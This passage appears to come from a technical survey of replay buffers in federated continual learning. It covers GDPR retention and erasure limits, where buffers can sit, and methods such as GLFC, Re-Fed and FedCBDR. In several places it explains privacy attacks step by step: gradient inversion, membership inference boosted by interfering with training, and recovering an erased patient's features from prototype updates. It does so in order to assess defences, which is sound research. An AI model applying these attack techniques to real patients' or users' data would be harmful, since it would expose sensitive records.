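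The legal version, Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, is broader. Personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires, even when it stays on the client's own machines. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, says in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that AI developers may use personal data to avoid errors and bias if they have clearly stated that purpose and could not achieve it with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data. Replay is used to avoid errors on old classes, so a hospital can more easily justify a buffer of real scans while substitutes give lower accuracy. If synthetic images ever gave the same accuracy, the hospital would have trouble showing that it needs the real ones.

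Article 5(1)(e) allows an organisation to keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as its purposes require. It may keep the data longer if it uses them solely for archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards. The article doesn't specify a period, so each organisation has to set one and justify it, unless another law, such as one on medical records, sets it.

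The usual rules for managing a buffer don't account for such a deadline. When iCaRL needs space, it deletes the images it chose last, so the first image for a class stays as long as the model has to recognise that class. Reservoir sampling deletes at random, so if a hospital receives the same number of scans every year, a scan in the buffer at the end of year 1 has a one in ten chance of still being there at the end of year 10. To respect a five-year limit, the hospital would have to add a rule that removes expired scans. If it then saw no tuberculosis for five years, it would have no tuberculosis scans left to replay, and the buffer would only have delayed the forgetting.

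Whether data must be erased depends on the individual. Article 17 of the GDPR obliges an organisation to erase a person's data without undue delay on any of several grounds, including that the data are no longer necessary for their purpose, or that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal ground for processing remains. UK law has the same two grounds, according to the text in Fieldfisher's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*.

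The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions to this right, including public health and scientific research. In the wording reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX, the research exception applies only as far as erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Losing one exemplar rarely does that, because another image of the same class usually serves about as well. A hospital with a single case of a rare disease would have a better argument for keeping that patient's data.

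### The proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Two of the changes matter for training, according to a Council of the EU paper for national delegations. A new Article 88c would cover developing and running AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, which doesn't require consent. A new exception in Article 9 would loosen the ban on processing special categories of data, which include health data. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data.

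The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they rejected the narrower definition of personal data and added standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of names and other identifiers with codes. A coded scan therefore remains personal data for a hospital that holds the key to the codes, and removing the names from its buffer doesn't take the buffer outside the law.

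The Council would also allow training on the basis of legitimate interest, with a right to object, and the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament and Council decide on an equal footing (European Parliament, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*), and their negotiations cannot start before then. The existing text applies until they finish.

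Even if the changes pass, a hospital would still need a reason to keep old scans, because a legal ground for training on a record does not remove the limit on how long the hospital can keep it. Patients could also seek erasure by objecting to the processing, since Article 17 applies when someone objects and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue.

### Who can see the exemplars

A buffer of real records can be kept in three obvious places. Each client can keep its own exemplars and replay them locally. Clients can upload exemplars to the server, which then does the replay. Or clients can share exemplars with each other, so that each has a copy of everyone's. The advantage of sharing is that a clinic that has never treated tuberculosis could train on other hospitals' tuberculosis scans.

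In all three designs, every client also receives the global model. The other differences are:

| Place of the buffer | The server sees | Another client sees | Someone who obtains one client's device sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client | Updates, or only their sum under secure aggregation | No records | That client's current data and its own exemplars |
| Server | Every exemplar, and usually who sent it | No records | That client's current data |
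| Shared among clients | Every exemplar that passes through it unencrypted | Every exemplar | That client's current data and everyone's exemplars |

A client that stores past examples in its own buffer sends the same kind of message as it would without one, so the commitments to keep data local and to minimise it, in the engineers' sense, still hold. The buffer can break the commitments on retention and erasure, but the client can meet both by deleting files from one machine.

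A server buffer breaks locality as soon as a client uploads a scan. Secure aggregation then does little to protect that scan, because the server already holds it. Unlike a local buffer, a server buffer leaves no old exemplars on a client's machine for a thief to find, but a break-in at the server would expose exemplars from every client at once.

A shared buffer multiplies the copies. Suppose 50 hospitals each contribute 100 scans. A stolen machine exposes 100 exemplars if every hospital keeps its own, and 5,000 if they share them. Suppose also that each hospital has a 1% chance of a break-in every year, independently of the others. A scan that only its owner holds has a 1% chance of exposure that year. A scan that all 50 hold has a chance of

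$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39.$$

A shared buffer also makes deletion harder. When a scan's retention period ends, its owner can delete its own copy but has to rely on 49 other hospitals to delete theirs, and some of them may be offline or have left the federation. Article 19 of the GDPR requires an organisation to tell recipients about an erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, but telling a hospital to delete a file doesn't ensure that it does. A shared buffer therefore breaks locality as soon as scans are shared, and it breaks retention if any copy outlasts its owner's deadline. A better deletion procedure could fix only the retention problem.

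### When the client holds the data anyway

Hospitals often have to keep scans for years for medical and legal reasons, and people keep photos on their phones because they want them. A local buffer of such data seems to expose nothing new if the device is stolen, since the thief would find the same images in the archive or the gallery.

This is correct if the client would keep the records at least as long as the buffer does and still has permission to train on them. A hospital can design the buffer to meet the first condition by storing a list of record numbers and fetching the scans from the archive whenever training starts. Once the archive deletes a scan, the hospital can no longer replay it. A thief who stole the buffer would get only the list, which shows whose scans the hospital used for training. Copying the scans into a separate folder is riskier, because deleting a scan from the archive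 does not delete the copy.

A hospital may be allowed to store a scan but not to replay it in training. Suppose a patient agrees to treatment and to the use of a scan in training, then withdraws consent for the training. The hospital can keep the scan for the patient's care, but it has to remove the scan from the buffer if consent was its only ground for training. Where a hospital relies on legitimate interest instead, the EDPB advises regulators to consider what people could reasonably expect when they handed over their data. Patients who knew that their scans would help to build a pneumonia detector in year 1 may not expect the hospital to be training on them in year 8, after it has added several new diseases.

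The argument also fails where training is the only reason to keep the data. A keyboard app, for example, has little other use for what its owner typed months ago. *Towards federated learning at scale* (2019) describes the system that Google built for phones, in which no training data leave the device and the server stores no individual updates. Each app keeps its training examples in a store on the phone. Google's engineers advised developers to limit the size of that store and, where appropriate, to delete old examples automatically after a set time. This advice suits a model that only has to predict what people type now, but replay would need an exception for the oldest examples, which may include messages that the owner has since deleted from the phone.

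Some institutions face the same problem with their main records. *Differentially Private Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2019) considers institutions that must delete historic data for privacy reasons, such as hospitals that cannot keep patient data permanently. At such a hospital, a local buffer would be the only surviving copy of the old records, so the claim that it adds nothing is false.

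When a hospital leaves the federation, it no longer has a reason to keep a separate buffer of exemplars for the shared model. If it was the only hospital with tuberculosis patients, the federation loses its tuberculosis exemplars. The other hospitals could prevent this by copying those exemplars beforehand, but that would break locality.

Eslaminia, Nahrstedt and Shao studied this situation in *When the Cross-Silo Federation Goes Offline* (2026), using measurements from ultrasonic metal welding. Three founding sites trained a model to recognise six conditions and then went offline. A fourth site joined with 108 unlabelled records, 36 from the six known conditions and 72 from three new ones. It could not access the founders' records, so its only possible sources of information about the old conditions were averages the founders had left behind and a few of its own records, if it kept them.

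Accuracy on the old conditions was at least 0.868 with either source, and the difference of 0.021 was smaller than the effect of a single test record. Eslaminia and colleagues conclude that a federation can choose between the two sources based on what it is allowed to disclose. However, the experiment had only 54 test records, too few to rule out a moderate difference. The local option also worked only because the new site had its own examples of the old conditions, which a clinic that had never treated tuberculosis, for instance, would not have.

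A buffer can affect privacy even if it adds no stored data. The client retrains on the same few old records in every later task, which can change how much the model reveals about them.

### Erasing what the data left behind

Deleting a scan from the buffer does not delete what the system has already computed from it. The right to erasure extends to these results only if they are still personal data, meaning information that relates to an identifiable person. The EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when it is encoded so that only a machine can read it, so a feature vector can be personal data even if a doctor cannot interpret it.

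Prototypes are the easiest of these to correct. If a hospital's prototype μ is the mean feature of $n$ scans and one patient asks for the erasure of scan $x$, the hospital can compute the mean without it:

$$\mu' = \frac{n\mu - \varphi(x)}{n-1}.$$

The hospital must correct the prototype before deleting the scan, and it must compute $\varphi(x)$ with the same version of the network that produced $\mu$. But if it then sends out the corrected prototype $\mu'$, anyone who kept the old one can compute the exact features of the patient who wanted to be forgotten, $\varphi(x) = n\mu - (n-1)\mu'$. For example, if the mean over six patients is 4.0 before the erasure and 3.2 after it, the erased value is 6 × 4.0 − 5 × 3.2 = 8. The same arithmetic works for every entry of a longer vector. The hospital can avoid this disclosure by waiting until several records have changed before sending a correction,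 but this delays the update.

The problem is worse when a prototype averages only a few records. Each site's prototypes in the welding experiment averaged six, and a hospital with one case of a disease would send out that patient's feature vector as the "average". Welding records are not personal data, so the experiment put no one's privacy at risk. But the founders' prototypes were meant to stay in use after the founders left, and in a hospital version nobody would be left to correct them.

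Generators and trained weights have no such formula. The EDPB holds that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model designed to supply personal data about the people in its training set can never count as anonymous, and the EDPB's example is a generator that mimics one individual's voice. A replay generator is meant to produce new images typical of a class, so it falls under the general test, as do a classifier's weights. Under that test, a model is anonymous only if the chances of extracting anyone's personal data from it directly and of obtaining them by querying it are both insignificant, given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. A generator that sometimes reproduces a training scan would fail this test.

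The EDPB also expects regulators to treat a publicly available model differently from one that only employees can use. A federation of a million phones is closer to the public case, since every participant gets the weights and can examine them at length, while a federation of ten hospitals is closer to the internal one. If a model passes the test, the GDPR does not apply to its later use; otherwise, the personal data inside it remain subject to the GDPR, including the right to erasure.

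The opinion gives no procedure for removing one person's influence from a lawfully trained model. It lists unlearning, which attempts to do this, among the extra safeguards an organisation can offer. If the training was unlawful, regulators can order the organisation to delete part of the dataset or, when that is impossible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Hospitals that shared exemplars without a legal ground could therefore lose the model as well as the buffer.

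The most reliable way to remove one record's influence is to retrain the model without that record, but keeping a promise to delete data on schedule can make this impossible. A hospital that deleted its year-1 scans on time no longer has the other scans it would need to retrain a generator. If one of those patients later asks for erasure and the generator turns out not to be anonymous, the hospital may have to delete the whole generator.

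It is safer to establish anonymity before deleting the data. Farquhar and Gal's design moves toward this by discarding each dataset after use and keeping only a generator trained with differential privacy. The EDPB tells regulators to look for such techniques, but it treats no single one as conclusive, and it accepts a successful test against known attacks only as evidence of resistance to those attacks. A generator that looks anonymous when the hospital deletes the scans may therefore stop being anonymous when someone invents a better attack.

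## Keeping exemplars on each client

When each client replays its own exemplars, the data stays on that client, but the client can replay only examples it has seen itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested how this restriction affects performance. They trained a model on a sequence of tasks in three ways: on new data alone, with exemplars that each client had kept from its own earlier data, and with exemplars that the server had collected from all clients and distributed to them. The model did clearly better with local exemplars than with new data alone, and much better again with pooled exemplars. They included the pooled version only as a comparison, because it breaks the rules of federated learning.

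### Why local buffers fall short

A client's buffer is as skewed as its data. Splitting CIFAR-100 among five clients with β = 0.5 gives a client fewer than five of a given class's 500 training images about 15% of the time. At β = 0.1, this happens more than half the time. No rule for choosing exemplars can make up for images the client never had, so a hospital without tuberculosis scans adds to global forgetting even if it keeps a buffer.

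A client's buffer also helps only in rounds when that client takes part. If a federation has 120 hospitals and the server picks ten per round, the only hospital with tuberculosis exemplars replays them in one round out of twelve on average. If that hospital leaves permanently, the federation loses those exemplars. With a pooled buffer, every participating client replays every class in every round. Pooling may also give each client more images, which could account for some of its advantage in the test.

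### How GLFC trains each client

Dong and colleagues designed GLFC (global-local forgetting compensation) to deal with both local and global forgetting. Each client has a memory (2,000 images in most of their experiments) and fills it the same way iCaRL does.

A client first has to notice that new classes have arrived. Unfamiliar labels are not enough, because a disease that is new to one hospital may be old to the federation. A drop in accuracy is not enough either, because accuracy can also drop when the server happens to pick a different set of clients. Instead, at the start of each round the client runs the global model on its current training data and computes the average entropy of the predictions,

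$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c,$$

which is zero when the model is certain and largest when it spreads its probability evenly. If $H$ has risen by at least 1.2 since the previous round, the client concludes that it has new classes, updates its exemplars and stores a copy of an old model. With natural logarithms, a rise of 1.2 is the difference between complete certainty and an even split among about three classes. A new scanner that makes the model unsure could trigger the same alarm, and a virus that the model confidently mistakes for pneumonia might not trigger it.

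The client then trains on new images and exemplars together and gives each image a weight. If $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct class, the weight is $1 - p_y$ divided by the average of $1 - p_y$ over the images in the batch from the same group. The two groups are the old classes and the new ones. For example, if $1 - p_y$ averages 0.4 over the exemplars in a batch, an exemplar with $p_y = 0.2$ gets a weight of 2. This directs training towards the old images that the model is forgetting fastest. But the weights in each group average one, so the rule does not compensate for the small number of exemplars.

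The second part of the loss is a form of distillation. The client takes the vector that marks the correct class with a one and replaces the entries for all old classes with the old model's probabilities. For a scan of the new virus, the target might be 0.7 for pneumonia, 0.1 for tuberculosis and 1 for the virus. The new model learns to recognize the virus and retains the information that the scan resembles pneumonia. From the second task on, the two parts of the loss have equal weight.

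Distillation works better with a better old model as teacher. Each client could choose the model that did best on its own data, but a hospital without tuberculosis scans cannot tell which model recognises tuberculosis. GLFC therefore adds a second server, the proxy server, which chooses one teacher for all clients.

### The images that reach the proxy server

The proxy server needs test images to compare the models, and it gets them from the clients:

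1. For each new class, a client picks the one image whose features are closest to the class average.
2. The client alters this image slightly.
3. It runs the altered image through a small four-layer network, computes the gradient of the loss, and sends the gradient to the proxy server.
4. The proxy server starts from random noise and adjusts it until it produces the same gradient. It reads the label from the signs in the last layer's gradient.
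5. In each later round, the proxy server tests the global model on the reconstructed images. The most accurate model becomes the teacher for the next task.

The fourth step is gradient inversion, better known as an attack on federated learning, and GLFC depends on it succeeding. The original exemplars never leave the client, but an image made from a real record does for each new class. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Efficient Replay in Federated Incremental Learning* that such reconstruction may leak local data.

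The alteration in the second step is meant to prevent this. The client adds random noise to the image's features, with a standard deviation one tenth of the natural spread of the features in that class. It then changes the image by gradient descent so that the model still assigns the noisy features to the correct class. Dong and colleagues expect an attacker who reconstructs the result to learn little of use, and they show some examples.

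The paper does not derive a bound of the kind that differential privacy gives, and the images have to resemble their classes well enough to test a classifier, which limits how much information they can hide. The noise also shrinks as the spread of the class does. If a hospital has a single case of a disease, the spread and the noise are both zero, so the "representative" image is that patient's scan, changed only by the gradient descent.

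The proxy server also shuffles the gradients it receives so that it cannot trace them to particular clients. This protects clients only if the proxy server follows the protocol, since it does the shuffling itself. Dong and colleagues had objected to telling a server when and where new classes appear, but a GLFC client sends these gradients to the proxy server exactly when it detects a new class. The main server does not receive the gradients, so it does not get this information unless the two servers cooperate.

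The proxy server improves accuracy modestly. In ten-task experiments, removing it lowered average incremental accuracy from 66.9% to 64.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 57.0% to 52.8% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Even without it, GLFC did better than a federated version of iCaRL, which reached 51.8% and 46.5%. Hospitals unwilling to send out reconstructible images could therefore drop the proxy server and keep most of GLFC's improvement over federated iCaRL.

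### How much memory each client needs

Dong and colleagues also varied the memory, using CIFAR-100 in five tasks. The entries are accuracies in per cent:

| Images per client | After task 1 | After task 5 | Average over all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 71.3 | 38.3 | 50.9 |
| 1,000 | 71.0 | 42.3 | 54.5 |
| 1,500 | 71.0 | 44.0 | 56.1 |
| 2,000 | 72.0 | 45.7 | 58.1 |

The first column hardly changes because there is nothing to replay during the first task. After that, more memory helped throughout the range.

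Together, these buffers are large relative to the dataset. The experiments began with 30 clients and added more with later tasks. Thirty clients with room for 2,000 images each can store 60,000, which is more than the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. Unless several clients held the same images, the largest buffers could have kept the whole training set. Even 500 images per client adds up to 30% of it. The original iCaRL experiments used 2,000 exemplars in total.

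Storage space rarely limits the replay buffer when images are as small as those in CIFAR-100. *Resource Constrained Federated Continual Learning* (2025) puts the price of iPhone storage at about $0.49 per gigabyte, eight times that of a computer's solid-state drive. At that price, storing 2,000 uncompressed CIFAR-100 images, about 6 megabytes, would cost a third of a cent. Medical scans are much larger, but a hospital usually has to store them anyway, and its promises about deletion are likely to limit the buffer before the price of storage does.

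### Choosing exemplars with a personalised model

Li and colleagues' own method, Re-Fed, tries to fill the buffer with more useful records while sending nothing beyond the usual model updates. When a new task arrives, each client trains an extra model $v$ on its old records and keeps this model to itself. Every training step is

$$v \leftarrow v - \eta\Big(\sum_i \nabla \ell(v; x_i, y_i) + \frac{1-\lambda}{2\lambda}\,(v - w)\Big),$$

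where $w$ is the global model. The last term pulls $v$ towards $w$, so the extra model reflects both the client's own data and what the federation has learned. The factor in front of it is 2 when λ = 0.2 and only 0.125 when λ = 0.8.

At each step $p$, the client notes the size $G_p(x)$ of the gradient that each record produces, and it gives the record the score

$$I(x) = \sum_p \frac{G_p(x)}{p}.$$

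Early steps count more toward a record's score. A record with gradients of 4, 2 and 1 over three steps scores 4/1 + 2/2 + 1/3 = 5.33. The client keeps the records with the highest scores, on the theory that records with small gradients have little effect on training and are the safest to drop.

The best λ depends on how much the clients' data differ. On Tiny ImageNet, Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top ten. With very skewed data, accuracy was 22.3% at λ = 0.2 and 18.0% at λ = 0.8. With nearly even data, it was 29.0% at λ = 0.2 and 32.1% at λ = 0.8. The global model was therefore more useful for choosing exemplars when a client's own data were less representative of the other clients' data.

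Selecting exemplars carefully helps only when storage is limited. On CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, each with room for 1,000 images, Re-Fed reached 25.6% and federated averaging with naive caching reached 17.2%. With room for 2,000 images, they reached 28.4% and 23.6%, and with room for 3,000, both reached 29.9%. At that size, the clients together could store the whole dataset, so they no longer had to choose which images to keep.

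The score also does not account for class. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Class-wise Balancing Data Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning*, examined which CIFAR-100 images Re-Fed kept. In one run it kept nearly 100 images from each of two classes but fewer than ten from another, and in a different run one class disappeared from the buffers. A large gradient shows only that the model fits a record poorly, and that record may be an informative scan or a mislabelled one.

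### Balancing the classes across clients

In Qi and colleagues' method, FedCBDR, the server chooses the exemplars, but they stay on the clients. At the end of a task, each client uses the global model to compute a feature vector for every record and uploads these vectors in disguised form. The server works out which records would make a balanced buffer and sends back their index numbers.

The selection relies on leverage scores, which measure how much a record adds to the range of directions the feature vectors cover. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row of features for every record in the federation. The singular value decomposition of $X$ is $X = U\Sigma V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular and have length one, and $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries, the singular values, are positive. The leverage score of a record is the squared length of its row in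 $U$.

Suppose client A has two scans, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and client B has one, with features (1, 0). The two scans with features (1, 0) score ½ each because they share a direction. The scan with features (0, 1) scores 1 because no other scan shares its direction.

This can balance classes even though the formula uses no labels. If each disease had its own direction, 400 pneumonia scans would have a combined score of 1, and so would ten tuberculosis scans. Drawing scans in proportion to their scores would then select about equal numbers of each disease. Real classes overlap, so the balance is only approximate, but in Qi and colleagues' tests the buffers held similar numbers of every class. On CIFAR-100 in five tasks with β = 0.5, FedCBDR reached 49.8% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for Re-Fed, partly because FedCBDR also uses a loss that gives old examples more weight.

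The published equations need two repairs. One is to $U$, which they define as a full square matrix with as many columns as there are records. Every row of this $U$ has length one, so every record would get the same score. The calculation has to use only the columns that belong to the singular values.

The other repair concerns the disguise. Client $k$ uploads

$$X_k' = P_k X_k Q,$$

where $P_k$ and $Q$ are random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. $Q$ is the same for all clients and rotates the axes of the feature space, which leaves the leverage scores unchanged. $P_k$ belongs to one client and mixes its records with one another, which does change the scores. If client A's matrix mixes its two scans in equal parts, both rows score 0.75. Their total is still 1.5, but nobody can tell from these scores which scan is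 the rare one.

The client can reverse the mixing by multiplying its rows of $U$ by $P_k^\top$ before it computes the scores. The description of FedCBDR leaves out this step. *Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2021), whose masking scheme Qi and colleagues cite, includes it.

### What the random matrices hide

Qi and colleagues describe the upload as privacy-preserving but offer no proof, so the protection has to be judged from the equations.

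A server working alone sees how many records each client has, because the disguised matrix has one row for each. It also sees the singular values, which the masks leave unchanged, as Chai and colleagues proved. These numbers show how varied a hospital's scans are, but not what any one of them looks like. Because all clients share $Q$, the server can also compare them. For two clients $a$ and $b$,

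$$\mathrm{tr}\big(X_a'^\top X_a'\, X_b'^\top X_b'\big) = \big\| X_a X_b^\top \big\|^2,$$

since the random matrices cancel. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared dot products between every scan at one hospital and every scan at the other. The server can use it to estimate which hospitals see similar patients, and perhaps which of them share an outbreak.

The protection gets much weaker if the server learns $Q$, and it needs the help of only one client to do so. It can then compute $X_k' Q^\top = P_k X_k$ for every other client, and from that

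$$(P_k X_k)^\top (P_k X_k) = X_k^\top X_k.$$

This matrix shows exactly how large each feature is across the hospital's scans and which features tend to occur together. If a hospital has only one record in the task, $P_k$ is a single number, either 1 or −1, and the server has the patient's exact feature vector up to its sign. Qi and colleagues used ResNet-18, a standard network whose final features are never negative, so the sign would be obvious.

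With more records, $P_k$ still hides the individual rows. Chai and colleagues proved that infinitely many datasets lead to the same masked matrix, so a server with no other knowledge could not pick out the real one. But a real server usually has some other knowledge. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (2009) describes an attack that uses known original records to estimate the rest, though it is inaccurate when the attacker knows very few.

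Chai and colleagues also tested their masks against a different attack, which assumes the data are a mixture of statistically independent sources. They built the masks from blocks of random numbers and varied the block size. With blocks of ten, an attacker who knew the block size recovered handwritten digits with a correlation of 0.32 to the originals, compared with 0.13 for random values. With blocks of 1,000, the attack did no better than random. They used raw data rather than features, so the figures may not carry over to FedCBDR. But $P_k$ is only as large as the number of records a client has, so a hospital with ten records cannot use blocks larger than ten, the size at which the masks partly failed.

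Chai and colleagues' scheme also has safeguards that FedCBDR lacks. A trusted authority generates the masks and gives each participant only its own part of the right-hand mask, whereas FedCBDR gives every client the whole of $Q$. Secure aggregation prevents the server from seeing any single participant's masked matrix, while FedCBDR's server receives each client's matrix separately. Even with these safeguards, Chai and colleagues' analysis assumes that the server and the participants do not collude.

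*Cross-View Lewis Weight Fusion Empowering Exemplar Replay for Federated Class-Incremental Learning* introduces a later selection method and similarly argues that earlier methods struggle to be both effective and private, whether they choose exemplars locally or through a global feature space.

### When all clients have seen all classes

Much of this machinery is unnecessary if every client starts with a balanced buffer. Kokkula, David and Baruah (2026), in *Federated Learning Under Temporal Drift*, tested plain client-side replay on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes in ten classes. Ten clients first trained on all ten classes for five rounds, then went through four five-round "seasons" that each had only three or four classes, such as coats, boots and pullovers in winter. The server used ordinary federated averaging throughout.

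Without replay, accuracy on all ten classes fell from about 74% to 28%. With replay, the final accuracy depended on the number of images that each client kept per class:

| Images per class | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy (%) | 28 | 65 | 74 | 78 | 80 |

Federated training without any drift also reached 78%, so keeping 50 images per class had recovered all the lost accuracy by the end. Before then, accuracy fell as low as 66%.

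This is close to the best case for local buffers. The buffers were filled in the first phase, when all clients had the same mix of classes, and did not change afterwards, so every client always had stored examples of every class. Each client had only about 100 images per class at that stage, so the largest buffer held practically all of them. The experiment shows that local replay can cope with classes that disappear for a while, but it doesn't test what happens at a clinic that never had them.

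*FlashbackCL* (2026) tests a harder case, with 50 clients and a mix of CIFAR-10 classes that shifts over time. Its clients use a version of reservoir sampling that gives each class an equal share of the buffer, and the server also uses a public dataset. In a comparison of five variants, balanced replay was the critical component. The full method gained 3.5 points over its predecessor on CIFAR-100 even without shifts over time, which suggests that balanced buffers also help with differences between clients.

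In many applications, no one tells the clients when a shift begins. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Task-Free Federated Continual Forecasting via Two-Tier Replay* (2026) deals with clients that forecast a changing series of measurements. Each client updates its model only when its recent forecasts have been persistently wrong. GLFC's entropy test has the same purpose, but forecasting offers a more direct signal because the client soon observes the true value and can measure its error.

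### Replay on requests to a voice assistant

In *Quantifying Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Federated Learning*, Dupuy, Majmudar and colleagues at Amazon tested local replay on data that people had produced over time, without dividing them into artificial tasks. The data were 50 weeks of transcribed requests to the voice assistant Alexa from 10,000 devices, with information linking them to users removed. The researchers split the requests into ten five-week periods, using the first four weeks of each for training and the last for testing, and trained a language model to fill in hidden words. In each round, 800 devices took part.

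Each device could carry over 10, 100 or 1,000 past requests into the next period. Even ten helped, but the model still forgot a lot. For most ways of choosing the requests, 100 gave the best results and 1,000 made the model worse. Most devices had far fewer than 1,000 new requests per period, so the old requests outnumbered the new ones and the model overfitted to the old ones. The best size for a local buffer therefore depends on how much new data the client has.

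With 100 requests per device, the two best selection rules slightly outperformed a model trained on the data from all ten periods at once. Replay also did better than a penalty that kept the weights close to those of the previous model. That penalty requires each device to store about 100 million numbers, which takes far more space than 100 short sentences.

The best rule is designed to represent all past periods equally. With a buffer of 100, a device that has produced 100 requests in each of four periods keeps 25 from the latest period and fills the other 75 places from its existing buffer. A rule that takes 80% of the buffer from the latest period performed almost as well. On a device with enough requests, the same buffer would contain 80 requests from the latest completed period, 16 from the one before and four from earlier periods.

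Such a buffer could meet a deletion deadline of a few months with little change, so a company that promised to delete requests after that time might lose little accuracy. Recent requests can stand in for older ones because people keep asking a voice assistant for many of the same things, but a hospital's recent scans can't replace older scans of a disease it no longer sees.

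## What a trained model reveals about replayed records

Whenever a hospital replays a stored scan, the scan itself stays in the hospital, but its gradient becomes part of the update sent to the server. The server averages the updates it receives and sends the result to every other client. Someone who sees the updates or the global model can test whether a given record was in the training data, or try to reconstruct the record.

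### Testing for a known record

In membership inference, the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model trained on it. If the training set consists of tuberculosis patients, learning that a record is in it reveals the patient's diagnosis. Networks usually have a lower loss on examples they trained on, so the simplest attack labels a record as a member when its loss is below a threshold. This can wrongly flag easy records, which have a low loss even when the model never trained on them. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) describes stronger attacks that set a separate threshold for each record by comparing models that trained on it with models that did not. Suppose models that never saw a certain scan give the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.3, and models that saw it give 0.9. A probability of 0.8 then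 suggests membership, though it would be weak evidence for a scan that is easy to diagnose without training on it.

Federated training gives the attacker a new version of the model in every round. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) surveys attacks including one that uses the model's confidence in a record across all rounds. *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) explains that a malicious client can also interfere with training by pushing up the model's loss on the target record. If another client holds that record, that client's next training steps push the loss back down.

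Attacks can be much more accurate when the attacker interferes with training. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports attacks on federated averaging with Texas100, a dataset of hospital stays, with 80% of the clients taking part in each round. An attacker who only watched was right 64% of the time with IID data and 62% with non-IID data. Raising the loss on the target increased this to 83% and 79%, and a stronger attack that poisons the training reached 90% in both cases. With a differential privacy defence, the strongest attack still reached 89% and 91%, so the noise in that set-up gave almost no protection against it.

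A server that receives each client's update separately can also work out which client holds the record. This attack, called source inference, would reveal which hospital treated a patient. Secure aggregation hides the separate updates that the server needs for this, but the global model remains open to membership inference.

### Reconstructing a record from an update

Gradient inversion, the technique that GLFC's proxy server relies on, starts without the record and searches for an input that produces the same gradient. In one simple case no search is necessary. Let a unit in the first layer compute $a = w \cdot x + b$ from the input $x$. By the chain rule,

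$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a}\,x, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a},$$

so dividing the first gradient by the second gives $x$ exactly, as long as the second isn't zero. If the weight gradients are (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) and the bias gradient is 0.2, the input was (3, 1, 2).

With more than one record, the gradients are summed. If a second record with input (1, 5, 0) contributes a bias gradient of 0.1, the totals are (0.7, 0.7, 0.4) and 0.3, and dividing them gives about (2.3, 2.3, 1.3), which matches neither record. Large batches therefore make inversion harder. Several training steps between uploads also make it harder, because the server receives only their combined effect. Replay should weaken this protection somewhat. The same few exemplars enter many updates, mixed with different new records each time, which gives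 the attacker many equations about the same unknowns.

*Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) warns that membership inference does more damage when combined with gradient leakage. For example, an attacker could reconstruct a blurry scan from gradients, match it to a clearer copy from elsewhere, and then test whether that copy was in the training set.

### How traces of an example fade

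Jagielski and colleagues measured how long a model stays vulnerable after it stops training on an example. They trained two copies of a model, only one of which saw a small set of extra examples. They then continued training both copies on the ordinary data and tested at intervals whether an attack could identify the copy that had seen the extras. They define an example as forgotten by the training procedure after $k$ steps if the attack's success rate is at or below a chosen threshold $k$ steps after the example was last used.

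In one test, an image classifier was trained on ImageNet for 90 passes over the data, each about 5,000 steps long. At pass 50, a single batch of extra images was inserted, repeated ten times. Membership inference, impossible before the insertion, became very precise. Its precision, the share of "present" answers that were right, took ten more passes to fall to about 65%.

Researchers planted secret phrases in the training data of speech and language models and measured how easily an attacker could guess them. They trained a speech model on data containing 20 copies of each phrase, then removed the copies and kept training. After 10,000 more steps, the phrases were about 330 times harder to guess, and after 50,000 they were only slightly easier to guess than phrases the model had never been trained on. A language model with 110 million parameters completely forgot its phrases within 10,000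 steps.

Repetition slowed forgetting more than almost anything else. The attack's precision took about 20,000 steps to drop below 70% when the image model had seen the extra images ten times, but was already below 70% after 200 steps when it had seen them once. Models also forgot difficult examples more slowly than easy ones. Examples seen just before a tenfold cut in the step size lasted longer too, because each later update was too small to obscure their effect on the model.

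Jagielski and colleagues attribute the forgetting to randomness that the attacker can't reproduce. In a test on small pictures of clothes, an attacker who knew the whole training set and the order of the batches could replicate the training run, and still detected examples with 97% accuracy after another 95 passes. They also proved a result for a simpler problem, estimating the average of normally distributed data by gradient descent. If training begins with either an example $v$ or its opposite $-v$ and continues for $k$ steps on random data with covariance $\Sigma$, the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between the two possible results, a measure of how well anyone can tell them apart, is at most

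$$\frac{2\alpha}{k}\, v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v.$$

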